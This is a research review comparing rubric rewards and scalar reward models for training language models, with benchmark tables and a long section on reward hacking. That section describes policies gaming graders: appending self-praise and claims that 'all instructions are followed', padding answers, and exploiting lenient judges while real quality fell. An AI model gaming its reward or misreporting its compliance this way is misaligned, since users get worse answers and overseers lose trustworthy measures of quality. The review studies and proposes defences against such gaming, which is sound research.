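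The rubrics from *OpenRubrics* close the gap in chat and keep the advantage on IFEval. They score higher than Skywork on two of the four chat measures and lower on the other two, averaging 48.6 against 47.9. That lead is too small to mean much when the scores come from two different groups. For example, the Apple researchers' checklist-trained model scored 84.1 on InFoBench in their own tests but 81.5 when Liu and colleagues tested it.

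They also trained the policy for medical questions. Its score on HealthBench rose from 21.6 to 22.5 with ArmoRM and to 23.8 with rubrics. But the rubric writer and judge had been trained on preference labels from two other scalar reward models, one of them from the newer Skywork-V2 series. The rubrics may have scored higher partly because they reflected the preferences of a better scalar reward model than ArmoRM. Training a policy directly on Skywork-V2 would have tested this.

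Skywork and ArmoRM are general-purpose reward models that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the same 5,000 medical prompts they used for their rubrics. For each prompt they collected a pair of answers, either from the policy itself or from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, which also wrote and refined the rubrics, labeled the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the stronger Qwen3-8B.

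| Training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating Gemini's answers | 25.8% | 0.309 |
| Reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one Gemini pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four Gemini pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
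| Rubric refined with four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training with a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone did worse than training with a reward model trained on the policy's own answers, and no better than imitating Gemini. The quality of the rubric therefore matters more here than the choice between a rubric and a scalar reward model.

The fairest comparison is between the two rewards that used one pair of Gemini answers per prompt. The rubric did better than the reward model on both measures, with a win rate of 26.5% against 22.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.316 against 0.280. This supports the argument that a rubric can make better use of answers from a stronger model. But the rubric also involved more supervision. The reward model received one label per prompt, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for the rubric and GPT-4.1-mini then graded every answer during training.

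Adding Gemini's answers to the policy's own raised the reward model's win rate by about four points but left its HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers conclude that these answers taught it superficial features that a judge favors. It is also possible that GPT-4.1's judgments reflect real quality that HealthBench doesn't measure.

The best rubric leads the best reward model by 3.7 points in win rate. With 1,000 test prompts, the random error in this difference is about two points, so the lead is suggestive at most. The lead on HealthBench is proportionally larger. But the reward models were trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, far fewer than general-purpose reward models use, so the results mainly apply to specialized fields where labels are scarce.

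Jia and colleagues kept the policy and the training prompts fixed and replaced a scalar reward model with their rubric system. During training, the judge compares each answer with another one drawn at random from the same group, using criteria written for that pair. They also tested a version that scores each answer separately.

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Rubric, answers scored separately | Rubric, answers compared |
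|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Almost three quarters of the 2.9-point gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. A policy trained by a careful judge may well become better at judging, but most users want a chatbot to answer them. Without JudgeMark-v2, the averages are 74.6 for the scalar reward model, 74.4 for separate rubric scores and 75.6 for comparisons. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the scalar reward model scores highest.

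The second-largest gain is on IFScale, which puts many instructions in one prompt. The rubric system includes programs that add or subtract a fixed amount for each checkable constraint, so this gain may come partly from those programs. A scalar reward model could be combined with the same programs, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

### Against the same judge without a rubric

The comparisons above all change the underlying model as well as the reward's structure. Comparing the same judge with and without a rubric comes closer to isolating the effect of structure.

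In the Apple paper, the judge without a checklist used nearly the same prompt as the judge with one, and both averaged 25 scores. Training with the judge without a checklist made the policy worse in six of the seven columns. With a checklist, the same judge raised the InFoBench score from 76.1 to 84.1. The same model also wrote the checklists, so the improvement doesn't come from a more knowledgeable model writing them.

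The checklist method has other advantages over the plain judge, but the paper's further tests rule out most of them as explanations for InFoBench:

- **Sample answers.** Checklists written from the instruction alone did just as well on InFoBench as those based on sample answers, with 84.3.
- **More judging.** The grader gives 25 scores for every item, not 25 for the whole answer. Cutting this to as few as three made little difference on InFoBench or IFEval.
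- **Checking programs.** Removing them lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8, which is still 3.5 points above the plain judge.

Sample answers do matter on the other two benchmarks. The policy trained with checklists written from the instruction alone scored 72.8 on FollowBench, about halfway between the plain judge and the full method. Its four IFEval scores average 75.8, lower than before training. Checklists that mostly restate the instruction seem to help more with broad requirements than with exact rules.

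The researchers also had the judge rate each answer on UltraFeedback's four general attributes. This raised the InFoBench score to 80.0, a gain over the plain judge about half as large as the checklist's. The average chat score was 43.3, almost the same as the checklist's 44.1. Criteria written for each prompt therefore seem most useful when the prompt includes specific requirements.

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on whether rubrics help because of their structure or because of the knowledge in them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In every condition, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer one rating from 1 to 10, and only the material in its prompt differed. In the bottom right cell of the table, the rubric's writer had seen the reference answer, but the judge saw only the rubric.

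| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a rubric alone adds 8.1 points, a reference answer alone adds 7.8, and both together add 12. Once the judge has one, the other adds only about 4 points, so the two seem to help in much the same way. Each gives the judge a fixed idea of what a good answer contains.

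Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells would overstate the value of rubrics threefold. In the main experiment, with about 20,000 medical prompts, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over the plain rating, but describe the gain over the judge with a reference answer as small. The first version of the paper gave scores of 0.249 for the plain rating, 0.316 for the judge with a reference answer, and 0.319 for the best rubric. By those figures, the reference answer alone could account for about 96% of the improvement.

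The rubric written without a reference answer still raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0%. A strong model could have put its own medical knowledge into that rubric, so Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics written by different models, again without reference answers.

| Rubric writer | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
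| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so when it wrote the rubrics, no other model contributed any knowledge. The policy still scored almost nine points higher than with GPT-4o-mini's plain rating. Even rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model produced most of the gain. This is the best available evidence that writing down criteria helps in itself. One likely reason is that the judge applies the same written criteria to all 16 answers to a prompt, while a judge without a rubric may apply different criteria each time.

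The judge gave one rating throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the criteria need separate scores. In the main experiment, adding up separate verdicts did somewhat worse than a single rating. The short list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

Models can also learn from experts by imitating their answers. Fine-tuning on expert answers gave only 20.4%, less than the plain rating did. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, found a similar difference on a larger scale. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base either to imitate the reference answers or with GRPO, where Qwen3-32B graded the policy's answers against the rubrics. The table compares the two methods.

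| Test | Imitation | GRPO with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.4 | 54.9 |
| HealthBench | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Average of all seven tests | 49.7 | 52.7 |

Both versions learned from the same documents, so the gains on IFEval and HealthBench can't come from extra source material. But they could come from reinforcement learning rather than from rubrics. A run in which Qwen3-32B rated answers using the reference answer but no rubric would separate the two effects.

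### Unequal teachers

Most of these studies use a much larger model for rubric-based supervision than for the scalar reward, so a policy may learn more from a rubric simply because a more capable model judges its answers. *OpenRubrics* is the main exception, since its rubric writer and judge have 8 billion parameters each and still perform about as well as the 27-billion-parameter Skywork.

The extra size also makes grading slower. Grading the WildChat answers took the Apple researchers 92 hours on eight GPUs, while training the policy took about three. With five scores per item instead of 25, grading took 40 hours and most of the benefit remained. A scalar reward model needs only one quick pass over each answer, so a developer could use it to compare many more answers in the same time. The studies use the same prompts for each kind of reward but don't equalize the computing budgets.

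The scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, are also old. Both date from 2024, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses them again as its scalar baselines, with the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy. In benchmark tests by Jia and colleagues, ArmoRM ranks answers with an average accuracy of 63.4%, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from the same generation reaches 67.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model reaches about 84%. A reward model that ranks answers better doesn't necessarily train a better chatbot, but a rubric's win over ArmoRM is little evidence of how it would fare against the best scalar reward model now available.

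### Tests that resemble the reward

HealthBench scores answers against physicians' rubrics, and InFoBench and FollowBench check lists of requirements. A policy trained to cover the points on a list has an advantage on such tests, whether or not readers prefer its answers. Chat benchmarks favor a policy trained with a scalar reward model, because they compare the overall quality of two answers, much like that model's training data. In the Apple paper, the checklist has its clearest wins on tests that use rubrics or lists of requirements, and Skywork has its clearest wins on chat benchmarks.

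Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on the rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench, which match the test as closely as possible. It scored 34.8%, slightly less than the 35.9% from rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers. This suggests that a reward's resemblance to the test doesn't fully explain the score. But all of these rewards share the test's basic form, so the result doesn't settle how much that form contributes.

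Gains are smaller on tests that don't use rubrics or judges. On IFEval, which uses programs to score responses, training with the checklist raised the starting model's score by 1.3 points, and training with the *OpenRubrics* judge raised it by 2.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 7% over the plain rating, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

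Rubric training doesn't always help with exact instructions, either. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained with a large bank of rubrics, improved on a newer version of Arena-Hard but got worse at IFEval and at IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. Skywork and the checklist showed the opposite pattern. What a policy learns seems to depend on which qualities its rubrics reward.

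Another concern is that, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the finished policies. It had also labeled the reward models' training pairs, so both kinds of reward reflected its preferences. But the rubrics could describe those preferences in detail, and a model from the same family applied them. The win rates may therefore make rubrics look somewhat better than they are, and physicians might have judged the policies differently.

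### Noise and model size

The main result tables give one score per reward and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. A few repeated measurements suggest how much such scores can change. The checklist-trained model's InFoBench score changed by 2.6 points when a second group tested it. Zhang and colleagues report two HealthBench scores for their imitation-trained policy, 0.300 and 0.309. The Apple researchers say small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

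By that standard, the checklist's lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench (0.6 points) and the *OpenRubrics* lead over Skywork in chat (0.7) are effectively ties. The eight-point differences between a judge with a rubric and the same judge without one are much harder to attribute to chance, especially since they appear in two studies with different policies, judges and training methods. Skywork's lead over the checklist on AlpacaEval is also large before adjusting for length.

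Apart from Jia and colleagues' in-house model, the policies in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most learn from a far more capable grader. A larger policy might already meet most of the criteria that such a grader can check, in which case training with a rubric would improve it less.

A policy's earlier training matters too. When the Apple researchers started from the base Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, checklist training raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, while ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8.

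## Do rubrics stop a model from gaming its reward?

Rubrics do not stop reward hacking, in which a policy learns to collect points without writing better answers. Policies trained with scalar reward models do this too. But rubrics make reward hacking easier to trace, because a developer can see which criteria earned the points, and easier to correct, because the developer can add a criterion in plain words.

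### Shortcuts in scalar reward models

A scalar reward model can give high scores for features that merely accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, and people judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time.

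These preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of the test pairs. People in the test also preferred lists, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. But a policy trained on this preference could still learn to use lists where they don't fit, such as in condolence letters.

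Prompted judges have similar biases. Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet chose the more flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Rubric graders are the same kind of model, so they may well share these biases.

Some faults are harder to spot than flattery. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, many of them about law and compliance. The flawed answers cite fake authorities, skip a step in the reasoning or drop necessary caveats, but most are about as long as the good ones. Eight scalar reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. One model did so in only 21.4% of the pairs with dropped caveats. A model with 20 billion parameters was less accurate overall than one with 3 billion.

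These tests show that shortcuts exist, but not that a policy will find them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2022 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human feedback and training smaller proxy models to imitate it, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score could keep rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern with best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. The problem therefore comes from selecting hard on an imperfect score, whatever the algorithm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with DPO.

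*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems against reward models that score the steps of a solution. With one of these reward models, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers also tested how much of the gain came from style by rephrasing the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rephrasing, even though nearly all the solutions were wrong.

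### The same curve with a rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A fixed leniency in GPT-4o-mini's grading could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

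In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts to study how a policy finds them. They added a 0.5 bonus to the rubric reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, blessings, a particular format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four features each, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the policy probably produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it much.

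On instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting the favored words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. Rewarding good answers therefore also spreads the favored words. This suggests that the shortcuts that look most like good writing are the most likely to appear early.

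Self-praise did the most damage once the policy learned it. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The bonus was artificial and large, so the experiment doesn't show how often real graders have such a weakness. Meta's researchers did encounter the self-praise weakness in practice, as described below.

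### When the grader makes mistakes

A rubric reward can rise without a real improvement if the grader passes criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the answer meets the criteria but is worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and on science prompts, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the training grader's reward and the panel's must come from the graders.

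At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and asked how many of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the grader newly credits a Lisbon plan with step-free access (weight 3) and travel times (weight 2), but all three panel members reject step-free access because they notice stairs. The rate for that plan is 3/5, or 60%.

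| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly passed before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these wrong credits would occur without any training. By the panel's count, the untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available points in medicine, so even a small error rate makes a large share of the grader's passes wrong, roughly 18% for GPT-OSS-120B and 36% for GPT-4o-mini. The strong grader's 15–21% is therefore about what its ordinary mistakes would produce, and the weak grader also started close to its own baseline. The sign of hacking is the weak grader's rise from 39% to 65%, but that rise has a second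 cause, because once the policy stops improving, a larger share of any new credits will be mistakes.

The policy trained with the weak grader also stopped improving on HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. Training with the weak grader still helped on this measure, but less than training with the strong one, and it went on too long. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrongly credited criteria, so using a larger policy does not protect against a weak grader.

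The researchers had a language model explain and sort 53,447 of these grading errors. They fall into three types of similar size:

- **Part of a criterion counts as the whole (36.0%).** A criterion requires three examples with an explanation of each, and the grader accepts a list of examples with no explanations.
- **The grader fills in what the answer doesn't say (34.6%).** A criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it. The answer gives only the recommendation, and the grader passes it anyway.
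- **The grader matches too loosely (29.4%).** One medical criterion asks the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A grader making this kind of error might accept a general remark that pregnancy changes the blood.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The grading prompt already told both graders to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so better instructions may not help much. Splitting compound criteria to follow the rule of one requirement per criterion should help more, because almost a third of all the errors came from criteria that joined two requirements.

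**A warning signal without a panel.** Using three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a signal that needs only the policy itself:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 requests.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it sees the rubric.
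3. Calculate the same average when it sees only the request.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is becoming more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if given the rubric. In all four runs, the signal closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, while the training reward kept rising until about the end and so didn't show when to stop. In medicine, across three policy sizes, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The improvement is modest, but the signal requires no grader.

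It can't detect a bad rubric, though, because it measures how closely the policy's behavior matches the rubric. It would also improve if the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong grader's medical run shows this second problem. On 500 prompts, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it. Both kinds of judging produced a clear majority on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel favored the trained policy when using the rubric and the untrained one when not using it.

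The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% goes to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the policy's share of the available inclusion points rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other points fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

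Longer answers also contained more false claims. But across checkpoints, the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of inclusion criteria the policy met. The policy seems to make more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims, and training on the rubric encourages it to keep adding them. This fits the medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

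The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns errors and unwanted content. This time, the judges without a rubric lowered their overall rating only from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller decline fits the idea that missing penalties were the cause, but the prompts also differ, and the researchers didn't train a policy with more penalties to test this directly.

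The same medical run raised the policy's HealthBench score by almost half, yet judges without a rubric still tended to prefer the untrained policy on the medical test prompts. These judges therefore caught problems that the rubric missed, which limits what the HealthBench gains in earlier comparisons prove.

The "rubric-free" judges had some guidance. They were prompted to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong. That last instruction fits the trained policy's main fault well. The experiment effectively compares a detailed rubric for each prompt with a short general one that ends in an overall rating. A judge told only to pick the better answer might have been less critical, especially since such judges often favor longer answers.

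The referees were also all language models. The panel's verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of medical and science experts, with scores of about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure. But that check covered only individual criteria. No experts judged whether the trained policy's answers were better overall, and patients or doctors might value completeness more than the panel did. Each of the four settings had only one training run.

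### What helps

A stronger grader reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

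Developers can also train a better grader. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts about individual criteria. This raised the model's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as o3-mini's. The original grader had accepted some strange responses. When a request allowed five exclamation points in a party invitation, the policy wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and then rewrote the whole text repeatedly.

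Meta's policy also learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. When a teacher asked for five jokes about numbers, it followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met. To prevent such tricks, Meta's researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that the last sentence be complete. With these criteria, the policy wrote only the jokes. The researchers say this fully addressed the problem, but they support the claim with examples rather than counts.

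The all-or-nothing reward rule probably helped limit gaming. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing any new criterion reduced the reward to 0. Under a weighted sum, a policy could give up the points for a clean answer and gain more by misleading the grader about the other criteria. The policy trained with the all-or-nothing rule also performed better, meeting every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 53.6% for a policy rewarded for the share of criteria met.

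Some rubrics include a universal criterion, which applies to every prompt. The one in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also rules out irrelevant information, and it gets the maximum weight of 100. Such a criterion covers tricks nobody has seen yet, but it relies on the grader's general judgment, much as a holistic rating does. The best evidence on its effect comes from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where a universal requirement raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered the unadjusted one. This would make sense if the requirement discouraged padding.

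**Negative criteria.** The imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggests adding more criteria that penalize errors, but a yes/no penalty stops deterring errors once an answer contains one. Suppose another sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 30% chance of being false. Adding it gains 0.3 points on average. If the answer is accurate so far, adding the sentence would also lose 0.9 points on average under a 3-point criterion for "contains no false statements", so the policy would score higher by leaving the sentence out. But if the answer already contains a false statement, those 3 points are gone, and each further sentence like this one raises the expected score. Penalizing each false claim separately would avoid this.

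The grader also has to detect a fault for the penalty to work. The judge in *Autorubric* caught only 14% of verbose answers. At that rate, a 3-point penalty for verbosity would lower a verbose answer's score by only about 0.4 points on average.

Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers, however. *Autorubric* also describes a policy trained on prompts from AdvancedIF, whose rubrics check whether answers keep to the limits in each request, including limits on length. The policy's average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When another judge graded a fresh set of answers, the gain was only 0.023, too small to rule out chance.

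**Hiding part of the rubric.** Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers in a group face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If each criterion is dropped with probability $f$, the average advantage of an answer, before GRPO's standardization, shrinks by the same factor for every answer. What changes is the noise, which has variance

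$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ik}^2.$$

Here $\delta_{ik}$ is the difference between answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average. The first leads because it meets one criterion of weight 8, which half the group meets. The second leads because it meets four criteria of weight 2, each of which half the group meets. When half the criteria are dropped, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

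The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have scored 67.5, ten points more than the best late average with dropout. A developer with a reliable warning signal might gain more from stopping early than from dropout. Putting more weight on the criteria that vary most within a group, an idea from several methods for preserving information, scored slightly lower in medicine than changing nothing (27.0 against 28.2). Claude scored the answers with the benchmarks' own rubrics, so these results provide little evidence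 about faults that no rubric mentions.

Other methods change the rubric itself. Some update it during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training starts.

Developers can fix a scalar reward model by changing its weights, rather than by adding a sentence as they would to a rubric. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Liu and colleagues edit the weights directly. A scalar reward model computes its score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is its internal state at the end of the answer and $w$ is a learned list of weights. For each kind of flaw, they collect pairs that the model gets wrong and average the difference in $h$ between the flawed and the good answers, which gives a direction. They then subtract from $w$ the part that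 lies along those directions. Across eight models, this raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Both methods require examples of the flaw first, as does writing a rubric criterion against a known trick.

### Which reward is easier to game?

No published study seems to train the same policy against both a scalar reward model and rubric rewards, with equal optimization, and track the results with the same independent evaluator. Yang, Wang, Mahmoud and their colleagues all trained only with rubric rewards. Their curves also can't be compared directly with the 2022 curves from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which plot scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) shows. The rubric studies plot scores against training steps, and one step can move a policy much further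 under one reward than under another.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closest to a fair comparison, since it uses the same DPO recipe for every reward. But its benchmark scores come from finished policies, so they can't show whether training had already begun to exploit flaws in one of the rewards. DPO is also a mild test of reward gaming, because the policy wrote all its answers before training began. Under GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward to score, so it has many more chances to produce one that exploits a flaw.

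Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with both kinds of reward, but GPT-4.1, which judged the results, had also helped create both rewards. The choice of judge could determine the result of such a comparison. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the same three models preferred one policy when given a rubric and the other without it.

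## When is each kind of reward, or a mixture, the better choice?

A rubric is usually the better choice when a request has requirements that a grader can check, such as a word limit or a medical warning. A scalar reward model makes more sense when people can recognize quality more easily than describe it, and the developer has many of their judgments to train it on. It also takes much less compute to run. Many requests combine stated requirements with matters of taste, and mixtures of rewards have done well on these.

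### Requirements and taste

Much of the evidence for rubrics comes from requests where some answers are clearly better than others. Zhang and colleagues left creative writing out of the general prompts they hand-picked for *Chasing the Tail* because a request for a bedtime story can have many good answers. Refining the rubrics raised the policy's win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on these prompts, and from 29.7% to 35.1% on a broader set from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The smaller gain on the broader set fits the idea that rubrics help less when quality is a matter of taste, though the two sets differ in other ways.

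*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that separate criteria miss how the qualities of a story interact. For example, a character's psychology shapes the plot's logic, and the plot limits which tones will work.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions, and set 42 prediction tasks. One model used only each text's scores on a list of criteria. A "full" model also used the text itself and learned directly from the verdicts, much as a scalar reward model learns from comparisons.

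The researchers measured how much of the predictable preference the criteria captured by dividing the criteria model's improvement over guessing by the full model's. The share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. It fell as low as 72% for individual coding tasks and 74% for individual mathematics tasks. Jokes were easier to describe than the researchers had expected: criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what was predictable about upvotes on Reddit's joke forum.

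Adding more criteria doesn't seem to close the gap. For short stories on Reddit, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the model's chance of scoring a popular story above an unpopular one from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the researchers estimate that more criteria would raise it to at most 66.8%. The full model reached 79%, which they estimate would fall to about 73% without cues unrelated to quality.

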